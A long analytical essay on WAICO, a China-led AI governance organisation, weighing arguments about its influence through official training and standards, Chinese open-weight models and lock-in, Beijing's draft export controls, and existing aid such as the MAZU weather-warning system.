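Milev argued in Singapore's Business Times on 20 October 2026 that WAICO does not need authority to shape how countries use AI. In comments for CEIAS in August, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 had described how an organisation might gain such influence by bringing governments together, training their officials and setting standards until its approach seems normal, after which its members promote that approach elsewhere. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of WAICO training anyone or recommending a standard.

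The Business Times' author page, *Eddie Milev*, lists Milev as manager and editorial lead of tech frontiers at Economist Enterprise, the arm of The Economist Group that sells to other businesses. Economist Enterprise combines the group's research division (formerly the Economist Intelligence Unit), its advertising and events teams, and its corporate subscriptions, according to Axios' *The Economist launches new Economist Enterprise business unit* (2026).

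Milev's essay, "The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club", begins with the news on 26 September of an AI dialogue between the United States and China, which he sees as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails around their technology race. He then turns to WAICO and, like Stanciuc, takes Xi's warning about national security as a rebuke of American policy. Milev counts 29 signatories, a figure that was out of date by October, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

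The dialogue suggests a limit to Milev's claim. China can discuss the most advanced models directly with the US government, so it hardly needs WAICO for that. Most WAICO members buy or adapt systems that others develop, so any influence over them would mainly affect how their ministries, schools and hospitals use AI.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, used China's 2025 proposal as the starting point for a much stronger organisation, which it compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That organisation would have had authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The treaty gave WAICO no clear powers of this kind, so its influence would have to come from persuasion and habit.

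### How the influence would work

Caster says that institutions matter not only for their principles but also because they convene governments, train officials, set technical standards, coordinate research and build lasting networks. Over time, this work shapes what people accept as international best practice. On this view, WAICO only has to become a place where China's approach to governing AI looks ordinary. Members can then argue for that approach in more influential forums, so WAICO doesn't have to replace any of them.

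Western countries have already done something similar through the OECD, which in May 2019 adopted AI principles that imposed no legal duties. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The EU's binding AI Act defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's. But unlike WAICO, the OECD had a large staff and decades of published work that governments already relied on.

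In a Ludovika post, András Hárs, a Hungarian lecturer in international law, points to the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules far beyond the EU. He says that India looked to the EU's AI Act as a template, but that delays in applying the act have weakened its influence. According to Brookings, the EU has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay may leave an opening for other models of AI governance. Still, companies must follow EU rules to sell in the EU's huge market, and WAICO has no market of its own that it could close to them.

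To see how Caster's steps could fit together, suppose that WAICO is operating and one of its members wants a chatbot for its government website.

1. At a WAICO meeting in Shanghai, the country's digital minister hears how other members use such chatbots, and agrees to send an official on a course.
2. The course teaches her to assess a chatbot with a checklist. The system should keep citizens' data in the country, work in local languages and pass a safety test developed in China.
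3. WAICO's Council recommends the same test to all members. Nobody has to use it.
4. Two years later, the official has a month to write the rules for buying government chatbots. She adapts the checklist, because she knows it and has no staff to devise another. She settles the details with two former classmates who are writing similar rules in neighbouring countries.
5. Three governments now require the test. At a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, their delegates propose it as the basis for an international standard. They can truthfully say that it is already in use.

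Nobody in this scenario gives an order, and the test might even be a good one. But the process could fail at almost any step. The official might change jobs, or her finance ministry might already follow a development bank's purchasing rules. She might also take a course from the EU or an American company and prefer its checklist.

The training would also have to reach enough people. If Xi's 5,000 training places were split equally among the 37 founding members other than China, each country would get about 135 over five years, or 27 a year. That would be a lot for Lesotho's government but hardly noticeable in Indonesia's. But Xi offered the places to developing countries in general. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get fewer than 40 over the five years.

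There is also a commercial reason to want this kind of influence. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, published two months before the signing, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that countries that set standards can strengthen their lead in technology and help their companies abroad. They expect the spread of Chinese standards to lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. In the example, a Chinese company whose chatbot had already passed the test could sell to all three governments at once, while an American competitor would first have to pay for the test and perhaps change its product.

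Chinese models could also spread norms abroad without any course or committee. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects China's wish to set the rules for AI with the growing quality of its models.

### The human rights objection

Caster thinks WAICO would make state control of information look like a legitimate option, along with authoritarian "tech stacks", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that a country's AI depends on. He says that China's idea of multilateralism is based on cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may control the internet and digital technology within its borders as it chooses. In his view, this leads to global governance in which human rights law and internet freedom principles place no real limits on governments.

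A technical test can include political criteria of this kind. Wong and Fedasiuk describe an AI safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Its "content safety" category includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. If the test in the hypothetical example had a similar category, a chatbot might have to avoid questions about a border dispute to pass. The official who wrote the purchasing rules might never notice, especially if she saw only a single safety score. WAICO's members could drop that category and keep the rest if they examined the test closely enough to find it.

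Caster is also concerned about who takes part. Governments make the decisions in a multilateral body, while a "multistakeholder" one also gives companies, engineers, academics and campaigners a voice. He says China supports UN processes that favour governments, rather than more open ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting for all these groups.

WAICO fits that preference. Its nine-page treaty gives no role to non-state representatives, as Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, notes in *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a review for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be observers, so a group like ARTICLE 19 would have no formal way to challenge a standard.

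Hárs similarly contrasts WAICO's silence on human rights with the Council of Europe's approach, which bases AI regulation on them. He welcomes the EU's unity in staying out of WAICO as a defence of common values.

WAICO's silence on rights has limited legal effect. Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and free expression, and joining WAICO doesn't release them from it. Georgia was one of the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, and has now also signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya was due to host the Internet Governance Forum in December 2026. These governments seem to see WAICO membership as compatible with their other international commitments.

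Caster calls Serbia's signature a "wake-up call" for Europe, because a European state has given early legitimacy to an alternative to rights-based governance. Hárs finds it "hardly a shock", since Serbia has received large Chinese investments. If he is right about the motive, the signature is weak evidence of Serbia's views on AI. Serbia also wants to join the EU, which would require it to align its laws with the AI Act.

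Treaties and EU rules only partly answer Caster, however, because the influence he describes mostly doesn't operate through law. A country can formally keep all its human rights obligations while its officials get used to buying systems that filter political speech. Whether that happens will depend on what the courses and standards contain, and WAICO hasn't published any.

### China's case for different national models

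Chinese officials present respect for national choices as a matter of fairness. In July, China submitted a position paper on cyber governance to the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity. In it, according to Caster, China promotes cyber sovereignty and calls for states to be free to choose their own AI technologies. Cao and Sun report that in November the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would develop WAICO through joint consultation, joint construction and shared benefits.

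China also objects to dividing the world by political system. In September Guo responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, that presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, quotes the remark and concludes that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the same case for developing countries, saying that WAICO strengthens their representation and voice.

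Much of this is reasonable. Most countries did not help write the OECD's principles or the EU's AI Act, and they differ in their languages, laws and religious sensitivities. A ministry in Laos may not want a company in California to decide what its chatbot can say. Caster's objection doesn't show that such a country should have less say over AI.

But China's argument doesn't address Caster's concern either. Sovereignty protects a government's choices from other governments, but it doesn't protect people whose own government uses AI to find and silence its critics. Developing countries can also have a larger role without human rights being left out. Every UN member had a seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, said that embedding human rights in AI governance would take practical work as well as declarations, Brookings reports.

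The UN Charter won't settle whether WAICO should consider human rights, because members could cite it on either side. WAICO intends to follow the Charter's principles, according to DENIC, and these include promoting respect for human rights. But the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

### The route to the UN

In the last of Caster's steps, members use more influential forums to promote what they have learned. The most obvious such forum is the UN. Magliveras, the professor of international law, cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, who had earlier suggested that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. Magliveras then asks how the UN could avoid this. He asks whether the UN could leave WAICO out of the Global Dialogue if WAICO produced binding rules on AI, and how WAICO's work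 could not be "one of the cornerstones" if the UN asked its scientific panel on AI to draft a legal instrument.

His second scenario is remote, because the panel is far from drafting a treaty. It has 40 members and is modelled on the UN's climate panel, which gives governments evidence on which to base decisions. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have declined even to recommend policies, because they think this would politicise the evidence.

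WAICO could reach the panel in a more modest way, through a short report that, according to Brookings, the panel plans on how well different tools for governing AI work. If WAICO had run courses or tested a standard by then, the panel could examine the results, and even a mixed assessment would give WAICO some standing.

The Global Dialogue is a more realistic route, but the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027, which will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. To speak there as an organisation, WAICO would need two more ratifications, a first Council meeting and an agreed position, all within about five months. Its members can already speak there individually.

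That makes Veronika Blablová's suggestion more plausible in the near term. In the same CEIAS collection, she writes that WAICO may matter less for shaping principles directly than for giving China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". The 38 founding members make up just under a fifth of the UN's membership. If every country voted, China would need another 59 votes for a simple majority in the General Assembly. The group could matter more in the negotiations before a resolution is adopted. The Assembly has adopted several of its AI resolutions without a vote, and countries that arrive with an agreed text have an advantage. But many of these governments probably sided with China on such questions before WAICO existed, so their support wouldn't show that WAICO had changed anything.

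American reluctance may help WAICO gain influence. According to DENIC, the US government rejects the UN dialogue, although Brookings reports that a White House adviser spoke in Geneva in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. The EU also took part and warned against a race to the bottom, so China and its partners would still face opposition.

China has already taken standards work to the UN without WAICO. About a week before the WAICO signing, the think tank behind the "sensitive politics" category launched an initiative at the ITU's AI for Good summit, calling on organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. Brookings doesn't say whether the initiative includes any political tests. WAICO could later bring in governments willing to say they had used the methods and found them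 useful.

### What has happened so far

None of Caster's later steps appears to have taken place through WAICO. China and other groups have done related things without it.

| Step | Known activity by WAICO | Related activity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Convening governments | None beyond the signings, which China hosted | World AI Conference, July 2026 |
| Training officials | No known courses | China's pledge of 5,000 places over five years |
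| Setting standards | None known | Chinese initiative on evaluating models, launched at the ITU summit in July 2026 |
| Taking joint positions | None known | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declaration, September 2025 |

The training pledge is hard to place in just one of the two columns. Xi made it on China's behalf, but Tsinghua CISS mentions the training places together with WAICO's launch, as if they were part of the same offer. Who ran the course might matter little to the official in the hypothetical example, but she would find it easier to defend a checklist that carried the name of a 38-country organisation than one from a Chinese ministry. This may be the main thing WAICO can add to what China already does.

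The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia, shows why a joint position by WAICO members would be hard to interpret. Its declaration at a summit in Tianjin stressed cyber sovereignty and inclusive AI, according to Digital Watch's *July-August 2025 in retrospect* (2025). Nine of its ten members, all except India, have since signed the WAICO agreement. If WAICO's Council endorsed cyber sovereignty, those nine would be repeating a position they had already taken. It would be better evidence of WAICO's influence if a country with no record of supporting cyber sovereignty, such as Senegal, began to argue for it after joining.

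Caster concedes that China's bid is so far more aspiration than impact, and his evidence fits that. The position paper and the list of signatories show what China wants and which governments are willing to listen, but not that any of those governments has changed a rule. He was writing less than three weeks after the signing, and the kind of change he describes would take years, so the lack of results by December is only weak evidence against his view.

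## The view that WAICO is a channel for Chinese AI models

Caster focuses on influence gained through training officials, while James Kynge focuses on AI models that anyone can download. In a comment for Chatham House, a British think tank, on 13 August 2026, Kynge argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would "lack traction" without models that people around the world already use. He says the models' popularity strengthens China's attempt to write rules and set norms through WAICO. Other analysts say WAICO will also bring Chinese AI companies new customers.

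### Kynge's evidence

Kynge's main example is Kimi K3, a large language model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled just before the Shanghai conference opened. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) describes reporters and delegates crowding around the company's booth. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which Moonshot says makes it the world's largest open-weight system, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Kynge reports that only two of Anthropic's Claude models ranked above it on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models. He adds that K3 costs much less per million tokens (short pieces of text) produced than the leading American models.

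To show the reach of Chinese models, he cites a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion total downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. He also describes a private conversation in which a Chinese official said that Beijing plans to vastly expand WAICO's membership, mostly in the Global South.

The download figure is large but hard to interpret, because one engineer may download a dozen versions and keep none, while a single download may serve a whole ministry. The official's remark is evidence of what China wants, but membership has barely grown since the end of July.

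The first 29 countries to sign the WAICO agreement also couldn't have run K3 on their own computers before deciding to join. Moonshot published the model's weights 11 days after they signed, on 27 July, the date it had planned according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026). The countries could have tried earlier Qwen or DeepSeek models, but Kynge doesn't show that any government signed because it liked a Chinese model.

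K3 may also be further behind than its ranking suggests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, discussed K3 with the council's president in Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He calls it probably the best open-weight model, but cites a joint US-UK government assessment that put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. The leading American companies have advanced since then. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

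This doesn't weaken Kynge's argument much, because most governments don't need the best model. Agathe Demarais argued in Foreign Policy in May 2026 that Chinese open models are cheap and good enough for most uses. She thinks they could become global standards that would be hard to displace even with more advanced technology.

### How a free model can lead to lock-in

Schaefer thinks China intends WAICO to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. That would give China leverage over them only if switching away from that technology were expensive, a condition called lock-in. It isn't obvious how a free product could create lock-in. Suppose an agriculture ministry in a WAICO member country wants to answer farmers' questions by text message in three local languages, and chooses a large open-weight model from China.

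1. The ministry needs somewhere to run the model. K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, several times the memory of a single AI chip. As McGuire points out, K3 is free to download but not particularly cheap to run, and it is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop. The ministry has no suitable machines, so it rents them from a Chinese cloud company that offers the model ready to use.
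2. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the ministry's own material, such as thousands of farmers' questions with answers from local agronomists. The adjustments fit only this model. Moving to another one would mean doing the training again.
3. The ministry's engineers learn how to word instructions for the model, which mistakes it makes in each language and how the cloud company's tools work. Little of this would help them with a competitor's system.
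4. Other services start to rely on the model. A crop insurance scheme, for example, uses its summaries of farmers' messages to decide which fields to inspect. Before replacing the model, the ministry would have to test the insurance scheme's software again too.
5. The developer releases a better version. It works with most of what the ministry has already built, so upgrading is easier than looking elsewhere.

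No single step commits the ministry permanently, but after a few years a competing model would have to be much better or cheaper to justify switching. Lim and Wen see the same advantage on a larger scale, because they expect AI diplomacy to help determine whose technology countries use and who gains leverage over the countries that depend on it.

### Why open weights also make it easier to leave

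Open weights also give the ministry some protection from the model's maker. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). So Moonshot couldn't switch off the ministry's copy or charge more for it.

If the Chinese cloud company doubled its fees, the ministry could move its fine-tuned model to a host in another country, as long as it had kept a copy of the adjusted weights, which a careful contract would guarantee. The engineers would have to learn the new host's tools, but most of the training and the connections to other services would carry over.

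Changing to another model would cost more, though the farmers' questions and the agronomists' answers would still be available to train it. The ministry would have alternatives from outside China. Scientific American reports that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed, and that the US start-up Thinking Machines released its first such model on 15 July. Kynge mentions another, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5.

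A copy of the weights still doesn't provide computers to run them on or a better model next year. A government can use the freedom that open weights offer if it has its own data centre and good engineers, but would struggle to do so if it rents everything from one company. Many WAICO members are probably closer to the renting government, since SESEC describes most of them as having limited technological capabilities.

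However, Chinese models can become very popular without the rest of the technology stack becoming Chinese. Kazakhstan's national supercomputers, for example, use Nvidia chips, so the country would still depend on the United States for hardware if it ran a Chinese model on them.

### García Herrero's doubt about the money

Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the French bank Natixis, thinks the weak point in China's strategy is commercial. In the CEIAS collection, she first explains why the strategy could work. American AI companies charge high prices for closed models and lock users into their platforms. Chinese companies give their model weights away, which should speed up adoption, especially in the Global South, where cost and access matter more than the last percentage point on a benchmark. If enough people switch, Chinese companies will set prices for everyone,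 and their American rivals will lose customers and the ability to charge a premium. She calls this a coherent strategy that suits China's strengths in rapid improvement, manufacturing scale and state coordination.

She objects that giving away the weights also takes away the Chinese companies' pricing power. Suppose generating a million tokens costs any competent host $1, and a developer charges $3 to recover its training costs. Another company can download the same weights and charge $1.20, because it has no training costs. Unless the licence forbids this, the developer must come close to the lower price or lose customers, and a margin of about 20 cents won't pay for its next model.

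García Herrero adds that Chinese AI companies already compete so fiercely that their margins keep shrinking, a pattern known in China as *neijuan*, or "involution". Technology shares have fallen even as Chinese laboratories announced repeated advances, and she takes this as a sign that investors doubt the advances will produce lasting profits. If this continues, the companies China is relying on to achieve its AI ambitions may not have the money to keep competing.

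Her argument is hard to reconcile with the strongest fears about lock-in. A developer whose customers couldn't leave could charge them more. If Chinese developers can't charge more, either their users don't depend on them much or the profit is made elsewhere. The second is realistic for Alibaba, which can give Qwen away and earn money from the cloud services that run it. A start-up that mainly makes models has fewer ways to do this.

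DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). That would pay for a lot of training, so the financial squeeze García Herrero predicts may be some way off for the best-known companies. But the investors will presumably want a return, which could make it harder for DeepSeek to keep giving away its best models.

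A ministry in a WAICO member country that built its services on free Chinese models could find that later versions are closed, expensive or late. Its old copy would still work, but it would fall behind as competitors' models improved.

### Limits from Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government could also restrict the supply of models. Eight days before the WAICO signing, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Kynge warned that stopping foreigners from downloading weights would make Chinese models less attractive.

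Xi encouraged open source in his speech, but CIGI, a Canadian think tank, observes in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that neither the speech nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In August, Webster thought Beijing had yet to decide how to balance openness with security and control.

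*What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, describes the options as ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft closer to the lighter end. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

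The draft treats some ways of using a Chinese model abroad differently from others. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanation, as Xinhua reported it, with details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence |
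| Access to a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection between a customer's software and the provider's computers) | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model on a company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation of a restricted model abroad | Export controls apply |
| Model trained on what China classes as "core data" | Export ban |

The draft does not restrict online access, which gives a supplier the most control over its users. Beijing would watch local installation more closely, although installing a model locally makes a foreign ministry less dependent on the supplier. Beijing may not have intended to encourage dependence, since its stated concern is security, including AI that writes malicious software. The automatic licence for open releases also reduces this effect, because a ministry could still download a newly published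 model.

The first signs after the draft suggested that Chinese companies would keep releasing models abroad. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration didn't open a new market. Z.ai, one of the companies in the July talks, published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model around the time of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

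Still, the draft would give Beijing a new power to shut off the flow of models. Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times arguing that China isn't doing so but is making clear that it can. Public comments closed on 15 November, and there is no sign that the ministries had issued a final version by early December.

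Washington has meanwhile made it harder for Chinese companies to train new models. McGuire reports that the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from leading US laboratories. Since 19 November, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. That month, unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

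On that description, the rule wouldn't stop a ministry from running K3 for its own use on Nvidia chips. But it could lengthen the wait for K3's successor, which would weaken both Kynge's argument and the last step towards lock-in.

### What WAICO adds

Qwen and DeepSeek became popular without the help of an intergovernmental organisation. Developers downloaded the models because they were cheap and good, and most of them have probably never heard of WAICO. WAICO would be useful as a sales channel only if it brought in users the models wouldn't have reached anyway.

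Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations at Shanghai International Studies University, says in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that WAICO could give China a "first-mover advantage" in new markets. He says it could do this by helping Chinese companies find customers, practical uses for AI and partner institutions. A China-ASEAN cooperation centre already connects Chinese technology with needs in Southeast Asia such as healthcare, transport and farming. He argues that WAICO could provide an "institutional backbone" for such work by combining separate commercial projects with training, finance and cooperation on rules.

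This view is most plausible for customers that free downloads don't reach. A software developer in Jakarta can find Qwen without help, but a ministry with no AI engineers needs someone to explain what the model can do, install it and repair it. WAICO could introduce the ministry to a Chinese company through the treaty's matching platform, which could lead to a paid contract for that work. The platform is for supply and demand among members, so American and European companies would presumably be excluded, and Chinese companies would have few strong competitors.

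Xue Lan, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University, objects to this reading of China's help. He told Eco-Business that China's concern about the digital divide is genuine, and called the idea that it will use technical assistance to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy". He may be right about China's motive, but Hao's argument doesn't depend on a hidden motive, because a training programme offered in good faith would still bring Chinese companies customers if it used Chinese models.

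The best test would compare the use of Chinese models in WAICO members with use in similar countries that stayed out, before and after July 2026. Malaysia and Thailand would make a reasonable pair, because both belong to ASEAN but only Malaysia signed. Kynge's download total can't be used for this comparison, because he gives no figures by country. Even good national figures would miss some use, because a model running on a ministry's own servers doesn't have to send anything back to its developer. Governments that already liked Chinese technology may have been more likely to join, so higher use among members wouldn't by itself show that WAICO had caused it.

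China's draft export controls are a more concrete reason to think membership could matter. Yicai reported that the commerce ministry, in its statement on the draft, promised "more facilitation and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint work on rules. Xi's July pledges were open to developing countries in general, but this promise is specifically for WAICO members.

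If a Chinese company wanted to install a restricted model on government servers in Kenya, a member, and Nigeria, a non-member, the Kenyan project might get its export licence sooner or with fewer conditions. The promise would make little difference to openly released models, because the draft gives them an automatic licence wherever the user is.

The ministry hasn't explained what the extra support would be, and no export is known to have benefited from it. China would also decide who gets the advantage, since its officials issue the licences and nothing in the ministry's statement gives WAICO's Council a say.

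## The view that WAICO packages aid and partnerships China already offered

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly collects work that China was already doing with individual countries. MAZU, the weather-warning system in Xi's pledges, is an example that supports her view. China was supplying it to developing countries well before July 2026, and Xi's pledge doesn't require China to supply it any faster. Her description fits less well with the hopes of some members, such as Indonesia, which wants technology transfer, and Russia, which wants customers for its own AI.

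### A container for existing work

In the CEIAS collection of 4 August, Blablová says treating WAICO as a norm-setting body "might be the wrong starting point". Cooperation on rules and standards is only part of its job, and Chinese officials also stress development, joint innovation and closing the gap in access to AI. She thinks that, on the evidence so far, WAICO looks like "an institutionalized container" for this existing work.

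Even if WAICO only packages existing programs, it could still be useful to China. Blablová thinks it may bring China more partners, build steady support for its positions at the UN and help Chinese models spread. She expects norms to spread more through installed technology than through documents. For example, if a ministry runs its services on a Chinese model, its staff may get used to the limits the developer chose, even if WAICO recommends nothing. Michael Caster puts more weight on training and standards meetings.

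SESEC compares WAICO's pattern with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, which also took in older work. Construction of Sri Lanka's Hambantota port began in 2008, five years before Xi announced the initiative, but people now routinely count it as a Belt and Road project. Many new Belt and Road projects followed, so WAICO could also start with old programmes and grow.

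Blablová also sees a possible gain for AI safety. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (get to ignore their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing of Chinese and other models, their spread would be less risky. WAICO has no clear power to order such tests, but 38 governments would have some influence as customers if they refused to buy untested models.

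The result would depend on what the tests measured. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, a US organisation that studies Asia, attended the July conference. He says in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that contacts close to China's regulators understood safety mainly as security and information control. A test built on that idea might make a model better at avoiding sensitive politics but leave it just as easy to jailbreak. But Graylin also found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international safety evaluation standard, possibly linked to the UN.

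### MAZU before and after the signing

MAZU uses AI to forecast floods, storms and other dangerous weather, and helps local agencies warn people. The China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service, launched it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). The launch took place at the opening ceremony where Li Qiang proposed WAICO.

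Some of the work predates the name. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Foreign officials, CEOs see AI opportunities with China at WAIC* (2026) that Chinese and Pakistani weather officials began developing a version for Pakistan in 2023. *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* (Gong, 2025) dates the first pilots of the city version to January 2025.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
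| 2023 | China and Pakistan start work on a Pakistani version |
| January 2025 | Pilots of the city version begin |
| 26 July 2025 | China launches MAZU and donates the city version to Djibouti and Mongolia |
| October 2025 | Pakistan's version enters service |
| April 2026 | China's weather service says it is expanding MAZU abroad |
| 16–17 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement, and Xi promises MAZU to 30 countries over five years |
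| 1 November 2026 | China delivers a portable version to Sri Lanka |
| 11 November 2026 | China launches the portable version at the COP31 climate summit in Türkiye |

First Time, a Pakistani outlet, is the source for the Pakistan date, and *China expands MAZU early warning system for developing countries* (Pack, 2026) is the source for the April announcement. In June, a month before the signing, *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (Wang, 2026) described the rollout of the city version across dozens of developing countries.

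China had deployed its weather early-warning system, MAZU, in Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti by early August 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026). That is about seven countries in the first year, and the same pace would add 35 in five years. To meet Xi's five-year pledge of 30 countries, China needs to add fewer than five a year if the 30 includes the existing seven, or six a year if it doesn't. The pledge therefore doesn't commit China to a faster rollout, though it may still take effort because the remaining countries could have fewer weather stations or staff.

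What the target requires also depends on what counts as using MAZU. Associated Press of Pakistan's *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* reports that the online version already supported users in more than 40 countries. If online access were enough, China would have met the target before Xi announced it. The city version had reached 35 countries and regions by August 2025. A year later the figure was still 35, but officials by then described the city version as in use rather than as a pilot.

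Of the seven countries with their own MAZU deployments, only Pakistan and Ethiopia are on the list of 37 WAICO signatories. Sri Lanka isn't on the list, but it received the portable version in November. *China's Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (Global Times, 2026) describes this version as a box that runs MAZU on site and can connect by satellite, so it should suit places with unreliable internet. *China's MAZU All-in-One Box Makes Global Debut at COP31 Forum* (Fu, 2026) reports that the weather service launched the box at a forum on climate cooperation among developing countries. There is no sign that WAICO was involved.

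MAZU also had an international setting outside WAICO. China presents it as a contribution to the UN's campaign to give everyone access to early warnings. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, co-sponsored the forum that accompanied the 2025 launch, according to WMO's *AI-powered meteorology supports Early Warnings for All* (2025).

All this supports Blablová's claim about where the work came from, but it is weaker evidence of what WAICO might add later, because WAICO wasn't operating yet. WAICO could add cooperation between members. For example, a glacial lake in Kyrgyzstan can burst and flood villages in Uzbekistan, and both countries have signed. If China gave each country a separate system, Uzbekistan's might not receive readings from upstream. A WAICO project could arrange for the two weather services to share those readings.

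Xi's promised cooperation centre with ASEAN has a similar history. ASEAN says China proposed an AI cooperation centre with the bloc in September 2025. On 24 May 2026, the bloc's secretary-general spoke at the opening of another one in Beijing (Kao 2026, *China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*). It isn't clear whether Xi meant one of these or something new.

### What governments hope to get

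Governments rarely give all their reasons for joining an organisation, and many of the officials who explained why their governments joined WAICO were guests in Shanghai at the time. Their statements still show that members want different things from it.

Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said the benefit of joining was that Indonesia "does not fall behind in AI development", according to Antara News (2026), Indonesia's state news agency. The deputy digital minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, called WAICO part of "equitable technology transfer". On 17 July, Angga attended an informal meeting of 26 countries to prepare for the new organisation, where Antara News reports that Indonesia proposed three priorities: research and technology transfer, shared knowledge on smart cities, and training for digital workers. Indonesia also called for affordable financing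 and support for local languages.

Existing Chinese programmes could meet some of these requests, especially training. Technology transfer is harder, because a weather service that receives a finished system can use it but may not learn how to build or change it. Pakistan's joint development of its own version comes closer to technology transfer. Konstantinos Magliveras lists six functions in WAICO's treaty, and none of them requires a member to hand over technology, so Indonesia would have to negotiate for it.

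Indonesia also cares about rules. It wants regulation to reflect the risk of each use of AI and each country's circumstances, and it wants WAICO to coordinate with the UN so that they don't duplicate each other's work. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was more ambitious. Xinhua reported that he told the conference WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI. At least two members care about rule-making, though Blablová may be right that it is the wrong place to start.

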